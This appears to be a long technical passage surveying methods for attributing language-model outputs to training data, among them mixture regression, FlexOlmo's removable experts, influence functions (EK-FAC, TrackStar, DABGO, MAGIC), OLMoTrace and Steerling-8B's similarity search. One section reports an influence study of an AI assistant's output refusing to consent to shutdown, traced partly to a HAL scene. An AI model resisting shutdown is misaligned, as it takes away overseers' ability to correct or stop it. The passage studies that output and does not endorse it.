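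*LinMix*'s main improvement is how it chooses the mixes. Earlier methods mostly varied the natural proportions at random. With hundreds of groups, such mixes are rather alike, so it's hard to tell which group caused a difference in score. *LinMix* instead puts the groups in random order and gives each one its maximum permitted share until the mix is full. Nearly every group is then either at its maximum or absent. The next mix goes through the same list backwards, so it contains mostly the groups that the previous one left out.

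Comparing hundreds of mixes also helps when sources overlap. If A and B teach the same things, removing A from the full corpus has no effect. But some of the mixes will include A without B, some B without A, and some neither, so both sources get credit.

Baniecki and colleagues tested the method on web text sorted by WebOrganizer, the scheme that Matlin and colleagues applied to Dolma 3. They trained 512 models with 30 million parameters for 24 topics, and 1,024 models with 60 million parameters for 288 topic-and-format groups. They then trained 1-billion-parameter models on the mixes that each method recommended. With 288 groups, the model trained on their mix scored 51.1% on a set of science questions, compared with 44.9% for the best rival and 43.6% for the natural proportions. With 24 topics, the lead over the best rival was only 1.4 percentage points. They trained each large model once,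 so the small lead could be chance, but the large one probably isn't. In a further test with 4-billion-parameter models and a corpus that included code and mathematics, the score on a programming benchmark rose from 30.4% to 44.4%.

Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By that measure, the 1,024 small models took about 2.6 times as much compute as one of the 1-billion-parameter models they were meant to guide, but less than a thousandth as much as the largest Olmo 3 model. Mixture regression is therefore a serious expense for a small laboratory but not for a large one.

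The weighted sum leaves out interactions, since each group adds the same amount whatever else is in the mix. In these experiments, more flexible formulas predicted the scores no better, which suggests that interactions among groups of web pages are small enough to ignore when ranking mixes. This may not hold for, say, a code archive and a set of mathematics textbooks. Chen and colleagues found that some sources can't be treated separately. When they changed part of a corpus, they could safely keep the old proportions for the other sources only if the changed and unchanged parts had little effect on the same tests.

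The values are also specific to one benchmark. For HellaSwag, which tests predictions of how everyday situations continue, the formula gave the maximum share to adult content and to pages on health, home and hobbies, and food and dining. This doesn't show that they are the most valuable pages on the web. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) accounts for differences between benchmarks by fitting a separate coefficient for each pair of source and benchmark. The coefficient is positive if text from the source improves that benchmark's score faster than expected, and negative if it does so more slowly.

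It's less clear whether the values hold for much larger models. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) compares two formulas for predicting a model's error. The best mix is the same for every model size under the simpler formula, but it changes with model size and the amount of text under the other, which fits the training runs more closely. In *LinMix*, values measured with 30-million-parameter models ranked mixes almost perfectly for models three times as large, but the largest model in the study was about an eighth the size of Olmo 3's largest.

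### Building the model from separable parts

The three methods above all estimate what a source contributed after an ordinary training run has mixed it with everything else. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Ai2 that keeps the sources separate from the start.

FlexOlmo is a mixture of experts, a model in which each layer contains several parallel networks, called experts, and a router that chooses which of them process each token. Developers usually train all the experts together on all the data. Ai2 instead started by training a 7-billion-parameter model on public web text. Each data owner then takes a copy of that model, adds a new expert, and trains only the expert and its entry in the router on private data. The public part stays frozen, so every owner's expert learns to work with the same public model. The owner sends back the trained expert but not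 the data, and Ai2 combines the experts into one model. Anyone running the model can withdraw an owner's data by leaving out that owner's expert, without retraining.

Ai2 combined a public model with experts trained on the collections of seven simulated owners, which were news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. The public model alone averaged 42.4 over 31 tasks, and the combined model averaged 52.4. The largest gain was in mathematics, from 8.2 to 48.5. When the researchers switched off the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and hardly changed on unrelated tasks.

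Training the public model took three days on 512 graphics processors. Each expert then needed 50 billion tokens of training, a twentieth of what the public model had. The combined model takes more computation every time it runs, because it uses 20 billion parameters for each token instead of 7 billion. Some quality is lost too. In a smaller version with four collections, FlexOlmo scored 47.8, while an ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the same data scored 51.5, though with twice as much computation. With equal computation and half the data, the ordinary mixture scored 46.3.

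Switching off an expert is a much cleaner experiment than unlearning, because the private data shaped only that expert and its router entry. The one exception is an optional last step that tunes the whole router on public pages chosen for their resemblance to each owner's data, which could leave a faint trace of that data after the expert is removed. Skipping this step lowers the average score only from 52.4 to 51.3, so an owner who needs a strict guarantee of removal should probably ask for a model built without it.

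Overlap between sources remains a problem. Ai2 removed news articles from the public web text to keep the collections separate. But a real newspaper's stories may also appear on other websites, and switching off the newspaper's expert would not remove the influence of those copies.

The design does make interactions easy to study, because seven experts that can each be on or off give only 128 combinations, and a researcher could test all of them without training anything. On a group of nine multiple-choice tests, each of the seven experts alone scored below the public model's 68.7, but the combined model scored 70.8. The experts may complement each other, although part of the gain could come from pairing any one of them with the public model. Testing the combinations would distinguish these explanations.

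This approach doesn't help with a model already trained in the usual way, and Ai2 simulated its seven data owners. For new models with a few large data suppliers, it seems the best way to measure each supplier's contribution and give each a real option to leave.

### From a source's score to a single answer

The scores in these studies are averages over a test, and an average can hide most of a source's effects. Suppose that adding a source makes a model answer 31 more questions correctly out of 1,000 but get 21 others wrong that it used to get right. The score rises by only one percentage point, although 52 answers have changed, and it doesn't show which ones. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) notes this limit in UnTrac, which works only for whole datasets, and adapts UnTrac's method to single outputs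 and passages.

A researcher could instead measure how a whole source affects one sentence rather than a test score. They could compare the probability of the sentence about loss aversion in models trained with and without Wikipedia or, in a model like FlexOlmo, with a Wikipedia expert on and off. The result would still not identify an article. It could also mislead. If arXiv papers also explain loss aversion, removing either source might barely change the probability, even though the model learned the idea from both.

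## Estimating the influence of single documents

To name an article rather than a whole source, an attribution method needs a separate score for every document. Influence functions provide this score by using gradients to estimate the effect of leaving that document out of training.

### The influence-function score

Researchers call the output under investigation the query. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, start from a model that has finished learning, so that no small change to its parameters would improve its predictions of the corpus as a whole. They then ask what would happen if one document counted for slightly more. The calculation has four steps:

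1. Compute the query's gradient, q.
2. Compute the document's gradient, d.
3. Work out how far the parameters would actually move. As they shift to suit the document, the model gets worse at predicting the rest of the corpus, and this creates a push in the opposite direction. The curvature matrix, H, records how fast the opposing push grows. The parameters settle where the two pushes balance, after a movement proportional to H⁻¹d, where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H.
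4. Multiply each entry of that movement by the matching entry of q, and add up the products.

In symbols:

influence = q · H⁻¹d

The score divided by the number of documents in the corpus is the predicted change in the query's log probability from adding one copy of the document. Reversing the sign gives the prediction for removing a copy.

Suppose a model has two parameters and the query's gradient is (1, 2). The curvature is 1 for the first parameter and 4 for the second, so the same small change raises the loss on the rest of the corpus four times as much when made to the second parameter. The curvature matrix is diagonal, so applying its inverse means dividing each entry of the document's gradient by the matching curvature.

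| Calculation | Document A, gradient (2, 0) | Document B, gradient (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| With curvature | 1 × 2/1 + 2 × 0/4 = 2 | 1 × 0/1 + 2 × 3/4 = 1.5 |
| Without curvature | 1 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 2 | 1 × 0 + 2 × 3 = 6 |
| With curvature and damping of 1 | 1 × 2/2 + 2 × 0/5 = 1 | 1 × 0/2 + 2 × 3/5 = 1.2 |

Document A has the highest influence score when the calculation includes curvature. An analyst who left out the curvature to save computation would instead name document B, which would then score three times as much as A.

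The last row of the table shows a compromise needed for real models. Developers stop training long before the parameters settle, and many parameter settings may predict the corpus equally well. The true curvature can then be zero or negative in some directions, which makes the formula meaningless. Grosse and colleagues therefore use a related matrix that is never negative, and add a constant, called damping, to every entry on its diagonal. In the example, any damping above 0.5 puts B first, so the choice of constant can determine which document gets the credit.

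These changes also mean that the score now estimates the effect of training the finished model a little more on the document, with a penalty for changing its other predictions or moving its parameters far. This is narrower than the leave-one-out effect. If a document mainly helped the model learn other documents later in training, the score may not capture that.

### Doing without the curvature

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the full curvature matrix would have 64 quintillion entries. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) avoids computing this matrix with TracIn, a method that follows the training run instead. When a model takes one training step on a document, its parameters move by the document's gradient, d, times the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) derives that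 the query's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the query, then falls by roughly the learning rate times q · d, where q is the query's gradient. TracIn adds up these changes over all the steps in which the model trained on the document.

Few developers save the model after every step, so the practical version uses a handful of saved copies, called checkpoints. It computes both gradients at each checkpoint and adds up the products. Using fewer checkpoints makes the estimate less accurate, but the checkpoint version has the advantage of giving identical documents the same score. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that the original version almost certainly gives them different scores, because the model trained on them at different times.

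Isonuma and Titov note that researchers often use only the last checkpoint because each extra one adds a lot of computation. This reduces TracIn to the method in the second row of the table, which misses facts that the model learned early. It also overrates documents with unusually large gradients, regardless of their content.

*TRAK* (2023) introduced a method that keeps a curvature correction but shrinks the gradients first. The method trains several models on random subsets of the data. For each model, it multiplies every document's gradient, a list of perhaps billions of numbers, by a table of random numbers to get a much shorter list. This step, called random projection, roughly preserves the products between gradients and makes the curvature matrix small enough to invert.

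Projecting gradients onto too few dimensions can hide a truly influential document among unrelated ones. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves that the influential document's score can shrink in proportion to the share of dimensions kept, while the scores of unrelated documents may shrink only with the square root of that share. If the projection keeps 1% of the dimensions, the influential document's score could fall a hundredfold and the unrelated documents' scores only tenfold.

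TRAK also did badly when Chang and colleagues tried it on a large search. It had found fact-stating sentences fairly well among about 300 candidates per fact. Among all 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences in their test, it ranked a fact-stating sentence in the top ten for only 0.1% of facts, and the sentences it chose made the right answer slightly less likely. They attribute this mainly to how TRAK computes its gradients and its failure to correct for the gradients' length.

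### Simplifying the curvature

Grosse and colleagues kept the curvature and approximated it with EK-FAC, which treats each layer of the model separately. Within a layer, EK-FAC builds the curvature from two smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. It then measures the curvature again along each direction these matrices identify. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million parameters, so its full curvature matrix would have 16 trillion entries, whereas EK-FAC needs about 21 million.

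The approximation made it possible to study models with up to 52 billion parameters, although the scores covered only the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a model's parameters. The largest remaining computation was the documents' gradients. Computing them for a whole corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining, and they are too large to store, so they would have to be recomputed for each new query.

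Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this computation. In the first, they used a keyword formula to pick 10,000 training sequences for each query and scored only those. This takes little compute, but it excludes influential text that shares few words with the query. In the second, they compressed the gradients of many queries to fit in memory together, so they could score training sequences for all the queries in one pass. They scanned at least 10 million sequences this way for most of their experiments. That is a fraction of the pretraining corpus, so they probably missed some sequences with higher scores.

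In the scans, influence was concentrated, but not in a few documents. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of the 10 million sequences, or 100,000 sequences, carried between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. For the eight queries plotted for the largest model, no sequence scored above 1, the score at which one extra copy would make the output 2.7 times as likely. Scores above 0.1, which correspond to a rise of about 10%, were rare. So the answer to "which page did this come from?" will often be a long list of pages that each contributed a little.

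The highest-scoring sequences can still be informative. In one query, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 sequences shared short strings of words with the refusal but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. A developer could learn something from that scene about where such behaviour came from, even though removing it would change very little.

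Word order had a surprisingly strong effect. Training text had significant influence only when words related to the prompt came before words related to the answer. By this pattern, a page that says "George Washington was the first president" could get an influence score near zero when a model completes "The first president was" with Washington's name, even though the page states the fact clearly.

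Because a sequence's gradient is the sum of the gradients for its tokens, EK-FAC can also divide a document's score among its tokens, which helps to find the relevant passage in a long document. The division is only a guide, since each token's gradient also depends on the text around it. When nearly all of a sequence's score came from a few tokens, the sequence often looked irrelevant to the query. Grosse and colleagues mostly left such sequences out of the examples they showed, because they couldn't tell whether the scores were errors or real effects.

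"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" tests EK-FAC on the narrower question of how a document would affect further training, using models with up to 810 million parameters. EK-FAC did about as well as a much slower standard method. The paper doesn't compare EK-FAC's estimates with the results of retraining without the documents.

### Scoring a whole pretraining corpus

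TrackStar, the influence method that Chang and colleagues developed, scored every passage of a pretraining corpus of 160 billion tokens. TrackStar processes each passage once:

1. It computes the passage's gradient in the finished model.
2. It divides each entry by the typical size of gradients for that parameter, which the training algorithm already records. This acts as a rough curvature correction.
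3. It compresses the result to 65,536 numbers by random projection.
4. It applies a second curvature correction, which gives less weight to features that all the queries share, such as the wording of a question template.
5. It scales the list to a length of 1 and stores it.

The query goes through the same steps, and the score is the product of the two lists.

The last step removes the size of a passage's effect from the score, so TrackStar ranks passages by how closely their effect lines up with the query. In the two-parameter example, A scores higher than B after the curvature correction, 2 to 1.5, only because A's corrected gradient is longer. When both gradients are scaled to the same length, A and B each score 0.71.

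This loses information but greatly improved the results. Without the scaling and the second curvature correction, the method ranked a passage stating the fact in its top ten for only 1.5% of facts, often because it returned long, irrelevant passages with large gradients. Scaling alone raised this to 39.3%, and adding the second correction raised it to 51.5%.

Chang and colleagues couldn't retrain an 8-billion-parameter model for every query, so they relied on a test they call the tail-patch score. They trained the model for one extra step on each of the top ten passages separately, then averaged the changes in the probability of the right answer.

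Passages that state a fact often move the prediction less than TrackStar's choices do, and poor search doesn't explain the difference. In the test on Wikipedia sentences, even the sentences that the dataset's annotations link to each fact raised the probability of the right answer by 0.52% on average, compared with 0.90% for TrackStar's choices.

Many of the passages TrackStar chose seem to have made the answer more likely regardless of the question. About 62% of the passages contained at least part of the answer's name. Others supported an inference. For a question about a man's native language, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess. A few were useless, such as a page about a gaming podcast, chosen for a question about the city where Cadillac was formed.

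The choice of query matters when tracing a model's mistake. Chang and colleagues normally scored passages against the correct answer, even when the model would have given a different one. They also traced the model's own answers to 1,592 questions where those answers were marked wrong. For 28.5% of these, TrackStar found a passage that supported the model's answer, in many cases because the answer was also right. For example, the model said that Ricky Gervais works as an actor when the dataset expected "comedian". Far more of the retrieved passages matched only part of a name, which suggests the model was often guessing.

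### Working backwards from the output

Berdoz and colleagues' method, DABGO, works backwards like the faster variant of UnTrac, but from a single output to individual passages. It relies on the hypothesis that influence is roughly symmetrical, meaning that if a little training on the output changes how well the model predicts a passage, then training on that passage probably affected the output.

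DABGO makes two altered copies of the model. It trains one for ten steps to make the output more likely and the other for ten steps to make it less likely, with a correction that discourages changes to parameters that matter for the rest of the corpus. It then measures the loss of every training passage in both copies and ranks the passages by the size of the difference, without computing a separate gradient for each one. Using both copies works better than using one. For the top three passages in the Wikipedia test below, the combined method scored 101.2%, compared with 83.4% using only the copy trained to make the output less likely and 22.5% using only the other.

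Those percentages come from a different version of the tail-patch score. Berdoz and colleagues train the model for one step on all the top passages together, then divide the absolute change in the output's probability by the original probability. A rise from 0.30 to 0.33 and a fall from 0.30 to 0.27 both score 10%. Chang and colleagues would record these changes as +0.03 and −0.03, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly.

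The tests used two small GPT-2-style models, one trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and the other on 2 million tokens of books from Project Gutenberg. The abstracts are fairly uniform in style, so attribution had to rely on their facts. The books are literary texts by authors with very different styles. In these tests, DABGO identified overlapping passages of 256 tokens rather than whole articles or books.

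| How the passages were chosen | Wikipedia, top 1 | Wikipedia, top 20 | Gutenberg, top 1 | Gutenberg, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.6% | 8.9% | 42.9% | 42.8% |
| Shared words (BM25) | 159.1% | 68.3% | 75.7% | 104.4% |
| Similar meaning (Gecko) | 43.5% | 14.5% | 127.5% | 258.5% |
| TrackStar | 3.9% | 10.3% | 61.7% | 60.6% |
| DABGO | 133.8% | 76.7% | 98.3% | 470.7% |

For facts, word matching found the single most influential passage, which makes sense because a small model often repeats its source's wording when it generates an encyclopedic sentence. DABGO did better than word matching when each method could choose three or more passages. In one example, the model's output described ancient Rome as "centered on the city of Rome", and DABGO's top passage contained that exact phrase.

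Models seem to learn style from many passages. On Gutenberg, DABGO's top 20 passages together had almost five times the effect of its top passage, whereas on Wikipedia the effect fell as the number of passages grew. Naming one page as the source of a writing style would therefore leave out most of the text the model learned it from.

The Gutenberg numbers are noisy, though. A single random passage changed the output's probability by 43%, so one training step is a large change for a model this small. Ignoring the sign of the change also means that a passage can rank highly because it made the output less likely. That may be acceptable for studying a model, but a company that used DABGO to pay authors could end up paying some of them for such passages.

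Berdoz and colleagues found that TrackStar did barely better than random choice on Wikipedia, although Chang and colleagues had found that it beat word matching. But Berdoz and colleagues left out TrackStar's correction for features shared by the queries and used different models and scoring, so their result is weak evidence against TrackStar on large models.

They also retrained models without each method's top 20, 50 or 100 passages for four outputs of the Gutenberg model. Removing DABGO's top passages reduced the likelihood of the outputs the most. This is better evidence than the tail-patch score because it tests removal directly, but four outputs from one tiny model are too few to settle which method is best.

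### Differentiating through the training run

All these methods approximate how a document's effect passes through training. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the linear approximation of this effect exactly. It starts from the query's gradient at the end of training and works backwards one step at a time. At each step, it calculates how a small change in the weight of each document in that step would have altered the parameters, and how that would have affected the query after every later step of training. Adding up these contributions gives each document's influence on the query. The method needs no separate estimate of curvature, because the calculation includes how later training strengthened or undid each change.

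To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of training examples, retrained the model without each set, and compared the actual change in loss with the sum of the removed examples' scores. The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, is the rank correlation between the two. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, MAGIC scored 0.97 when predicting the effect of removing 1% of the fine-tuning data, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance. MAGIC was less accurate for larger removals, such as 20%, because it assumes that the effects of removing individual examples add up.

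MAGIC also differs from the leave-one-out definition, which averages over many training runs, by predicting the effect of removing a document from one particular run, with the same starting parameters and document order. This is the relevant prediction for someone asking about a model that already exists. Fixing the run also gives MAGIC an advantage over methods designed to estimate the average, because it doesn't have to account for random variation between runs.

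*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a free software library that runs MAGIC, EK-FAC, TrackStar and an intermediate method called SOURCE. SOURCE divides training into a few segments and treats gradients and curvature as constant within each. The paper compares all four methods on GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, using 50 queries and 400 retrained models.

| Method | Part of the training run that it uses | LDS |
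|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The finished model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The finished model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

Quirke and colleagues advise people to use the method closest to MAGIC that their resources allow. The table supports this advice for fine-tuning a small model, where MAGIC has a large lead over the other methods. The score measures predictions for random sets of examples, so it doesn't show how often each method's top document is the right one. But a method that scores 0.18 is a poor basis for accusing or paying the author of a single page.

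In one case study, researchers fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on 130 million tokens, mostly text related to biosecurity, and used MAGIC to score each token. Retraining without the highest-scoring 10% of tokens raised the model's loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, while removing a random 10% raised it by 0.003.

MAGIC performs much worse on full training runs. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) used Bergson to study models learning arithmetic from scratch. On a full run of 30,518 steps with an 86-million-parameter model, the numbers in the backward calculation grew until 44.7% of the scores were no longer finite. Limiting this growth produced usable scores, but the LDS was only 0.17 to 0.22. Over 100-step stretches with a 152-million-parameter model, the median LDS was at least 0.86.

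The same experiments show how much a document's score depends on the training run. Lee and colleagues scored identical 512-token blocks of training text in runs with different random starts, batch sizes or training algorithms. The rankings had a correlation of at most 0.09 between runs, though broader patterns for whole types of text recurred. Even a perfectly accurate score may therefore reflect chance effects in one run, so a developer can't assume that the document will matter in the next.

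### Cost and storage

The methods differ most in what happens when a second query arrives.

| Method | Work per document | Work per new query | What to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | One gradient at each checkpoint | One gradient at each checkpoint, then a comparison with every document | The checkpoints, and the documents' gradients if they are to be reused |
| TRAK | One gradient for each of several models | One gradient for each model, then a comparison with every document | The models and a compressed gradient per document for each |
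| EK-FAC | One gradient for each batch of queries | One gradient with a curvature correction, then a share of the pass over the corpus | The simplified curvature and the batch's compressed query gradients |
| TrackStar | One gradient, computed once | One gradient, then a comparison with every stored passage | One compressed gradient per passage |
| DABGO | Two loss calculations for every query | Twenty training steps on the output, then two passes over the corpus | Two altered copies of the model and its correction for important parameters |
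| MAGIC | A share of the backward pass for every query | In practice, 3 to 5 times the cost of training the model | Enough saved states to reconstruct the training run |

MAGIC can be the fastest choice for a single query on a small model. In an image-classification test, Ilyas and Engstrom traced one prediction in 15 minutes on one graphics processor, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. With many queries, TRAK and EK-FAC are faster, because MAGIC's running time grows with each query and theirs hardly changes. At 3 to 5 times the cost of training, tracing one answer from the largest Olmo 3 model would cost between $8 million and $14 million, and the results on full runs suggest that the scores might still be unusable.

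A backward pass can also serve several queries by tracing a weighted combination of them. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, choose the combinations so that a small number of passes gives estimates for every query. They tested this on a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 examples. Tracing 500 queries separately gave an LDS of 0.995, compared with 0.55 using 100 combined passes and 0.39 using 50. Each combined pass also needs a second, forward calculation, so computation falls by less than the number of passes does. The loss of accuracy is large, but 0.55 is still well above the scores of EK-FAC and TrackStar in the similar test by Quirke and colleagues.

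DABGO stores little, but it has to read the whole corpus again for every output. Calculating a loss takes about a third of the computation of a training step on the same text, so two passes over the corpus take about two thirds as much computation as training on it once. Berdoz and colleagues call this impractical for models trained on hundreds of billions of tokens.

TrackStar requires the most storage. Its index of 365 million passages, which average 440 tokens each, takes up 87 terabytes, or about a quarter of a megabyte per passage. Without compression, each gradient would take roughly 32 gigabytes. At the compressed size, the 1.26 billion unique documents in Dolma 3 would need about 300 terabytes, or more if the analyst divided long documents into passages. A large company could easily afford that. Each new query needs only one new gradient and a search of the index, so TrackStar is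 the most practical of these methods for a service that traces many answers.

If an analyst knows all the queries in advance, Bergson can score each document as it reads it and keep only the scores, so no index is needed. With eight GPUs, Quirke and colleagues could run plain gradient products, the method that picked B in the two-parameter example, on a model with 72 billion parameters. They could run EK-FAC only on models with up to 14 billion, because the curvature takes so much memory.

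Access to the training run limits who can use these methods as much as money does. MAGIC, SOURCE and the full version of TracIn need checkpoints from training, which the developers of many open-weight models don't publish. For those models, outsiders can use these methods only on their own fine-tuning. EK-FAC, TrackStar and DABGO need just the finished model and the training text, but they can't score a document the analyst doesn't have.

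## Finding documents by shared wording or similar meaning

An analyst can search the training text for documents that contain the same words as a model's output, or for passages with a similar meaning. Both kinds of search take far less computation than comparing gradients and can cover trillions of tokens, because they compare text and don't estimate how any document affected the model.

### Matching exact words

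Ai2's OLMoTrace tool highlights the parts of a model's answer that occur word for word in the model's training data, and shows documents that contain them. Ai2 launched it in April 2025 (Liu, *Going beyond open data*, 2025). For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, one of the three models it first supported, it searches all 3.2 billion training documents, which contain 4.6 trillion tokens.

Reading all of that for every answer would take far too long, so Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, used an index called a suffix array. It lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. For a corpus that consists only of "the cat sat on the mat", the sorted list is:

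1. cat sat on the mat
2. mat
3. on the mat
4. sat on the mat
5. the cat sat on the mat
6. the mat

Suppose a model writes "the cat slept". In the sorted list, that phrase would go between entries 5 and 6. The longest match in the corpus must be with one of those two entries, so the program needs to check only them. Entry 5 shares "the cat" and entry 6 shares only "the", so the longest match is "the cat".

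OLMoTrace repeats this search starting from every token of the answer. Each step halves the part of the list left to search, so about 40 steps are enough for trillions of positions.

Almost any sentence contains short strings that occur somewhere in 4.6 trillion tokens. OLMoTrace therefore selects the matches and documents to show in five steps:

1. It keeps matches that stay within one sentence and one line, begin and end with whole words, and aren't part of a longer match.
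2. It calculates how rare each match is and keeps the rarest, allowing one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match, choosing ten at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping matches, and combines extracts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, the keyword formula, by how well they fit the user's prompt and the whole answer.

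The rarity score in step 2 multiplies the frequencies of all the tokens in the match. A four-word phrase whose words each make up 1 in 20 words of the corpus scores 1 in 160,000. A two-word name whose words each occur once in a million words scores 1 in a trillion, so OLMoTrace would keep the name first, although it is shorter. Liu and colleagues originally kept the longest matches. When they switched to the rarest, the share of top-ranked documents that a language model judged relevant rose from 57.1% to 64.3%.

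On 98 conversations with answers averaging 458 tokens, finding the matches and retrieving the documents took 4.46 seconds on average. The server had 64 virtual processors, 256 gigabytes of memory, 40 terabytes of solid-state disk and no graphics processors. The disks were the bottleneck, because each token of the answer takes 40 steps, and each step needs two disk reads in each of the index's 12 parts, for a total of 960 reads per token.

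The same judge rated the final version's top document relevant in 63.3% of the conversations. This standard was fairly generous, since a document on the right topic could count even if its context was slightly different. So in more than a third of the conversations, the first document a user saw contained an exact phrase from the answer but was about something else or something broader.

### What an exact match shows

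Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the answer, or even as evidence or citations for it. But they rely on a rule of thumb that training text with the same wording as the answer probably influenced it. This is plausible for long, unusual phrases, because a model that reproduces a distinctive sentence found in only one training document probably learned it there.

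Most matches are less distinctive. In one example, a model writing in the style of Tolkien produced "I'm going on an adventure", and OLMoTrace showed fan fiction about hobbits that contains the phrase. The model could have learned those words from that story, from many others, or from none in particular. Because of the random choice in step 3, a document missing from the results may still contain the phrase.

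Exact matching is more useful for checking facts, if the user reads the document. When a model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, OLMoTrace found pages with the same words. For most pretraining documents, users can open the extract, find the address of the original web page, and decide whether to trust that page.

Small changes in wording can hide a source from methods that look for exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tests OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name interrupts the match, leaving short fragments that many files share. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on stretches of 7 tokens, which rarely include a renamed item. On stretches longer than 15 tokens, it scored 29.7 to 45.3 points lower than the rival, on a 100-point scale that rewards ranking the true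 source near the top. These tests were preliminary, but the same problem affects any method that needs an unbroken match, so such methods are unreliable for checking whether a model copied a programmer's code.

The matches may also be in the least important part of an answer. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), researchers compared OLMo-2-32B's answers to moral dilemmas in several languages with its training data. Few of the words matched exactly. Of those that did, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision itself. A decision is usually much shorter than the reasoning, which may account for much of the difference. Still, a reader would learn little from these matches about why the model made a particular decision.

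In November 2025, Ai2 announced that OLMoTrace also worked with Olmo 3. The software developer Simon Willison quoted the announcement while trying out the tool. In a newsletter the next month, Ai2 (2025) wrote that the tool traces outputs "back to their source" and that it shows which documents "contain matching text". Only the second description is accurate. On 30 November 2026, the main menu of Ai2's website still linked to the Playground, the site where Ai2 had offered the tool.

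### Matching by meaning

A search by meaning can find a passage that makes the same point in different words. An embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The search then compares vectors, usually by cosine similarity, which is their dot product after both are scaled to a length of 1. TrackStar scales gradients in the same way. Two vectors that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have a length of 5, so their similarity is (12 + 12) / 25, or 0.96.

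Guide Labs uses this kind of search for Steerling-8B, the model that listed Wikipedia and arXiv as sources for a sentence about loss aversion. Over a few months, the company went from naming sources to naming passages, and it also changed its explanation of what the results meant.

When Guide Labs launched Steerling-8B on 23 February 2026, users could click on part of an output and see percentages for sources such as arXiv, Wikipedia and FLAN, a collection of instructions and answers. The percentages described how the concepts in the text were spread across the sources, although Guide Labs said they showed where the model's knowledge "originates". Steerling-8B sends most of its predictions through about 33,000 concepts with human-readable labels and about 100,000 that it learned on its own, so the company could look up where each concept was common.

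Besides asking for the actual pages, some readers objected that scientific-sounding text would nearly always be linked to arXiv, which also hosts bad papers, so a high arXiv share didn't show that a statement was true. Another argued that an ordinary model could produce similar percentages if given a list of datasets and asked to divide the credit, because each dataset has a recognisable style. This is the most serious of these objections because, if it is right, the percentages are guesses based on style. Guide Labs could have answered it by comparing its percentages with an ordinary model's, but the launch post doesn't include that comparison.

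A developer of the model replied that the first release shared only concept similarities, and that Guide Labs would later show how to trace an output to exact sentences and chunks. The developer also made a much stronger claim, that the company could find the parts of the training data the model had combined to create a sentence. When asked about bad outputs, the developer acknowledged that the model had made no mistake in any of the examples.

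On 19 March, Guide Labs published examples of outputs with the training passages closest to them in meaning, each with a score from 0 to 1. This was an improvement because readers could now judge the passages for themselves, but some of the passages were poor explanations. For the output "Barack Obama was the 44th US president", the post showed text about Abraham Lincoln. For a proof by contradiction that the square root of 2 is irrational, it showed a page about disproof by counterexample, which is a different technique. These passages are on similar topics to the outputs, but the model could not have learned from them which number president Obama was or how the proof goes. The company nevertheless wrote that the results traced the model's behaviour to "specific training influences".

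Guide Labs' technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, came out no earlier than June and is worded much more carefully. Under the heading "Similarity not causation", the company says it doesn't claim training influence and requires only that the model represent the passages and its output similarly. But a later section introduces the same feature as a way to find the "most influential" training examples, before calling it a proxy for influence.

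### How Steerling-8B finds a passage

Guide Labs prepares the training data once, in three steps:

1. It divides the text into chunks by adding sentences together until they reach about 150 tokens for web pages, or 256 for mathematics and code. This gives about 11 billion chunks from 1.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 136 tokens per chunk.
2. An embedding model with 0.6 billion parameters, adapted from Qwen3, turns each chunk into a vector of 1,024 numbers. Guide Labs was already running this model on every chunk to label its concepts, so saving the vectors required no extra pass over the corpus.
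3. The indexing software sorts the vectors into clusters and compresses them.

When a user asks about an output, the search has three more steps:

1. Steerling-8B reads each chunk of the output, and the system averages its internal states into a vector of 4,096 numbers.
2. A small network, the learned projection, converts that into 1,024 numbers of the kind in the index.
3. The search compares the result with the vectors in the nearest clusters and returns the chunks with the highest cosine similarity.

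Product quantization compresses the index to a practical size. At full precision, a chunk's vector takes 4,096 bytes, at 4 bytes per number. Product quantization cuts the vector into pieces and replaces each piece with a short code for the most similar entry in a table of typical pieces. This reduces the vector to 64 bytes.

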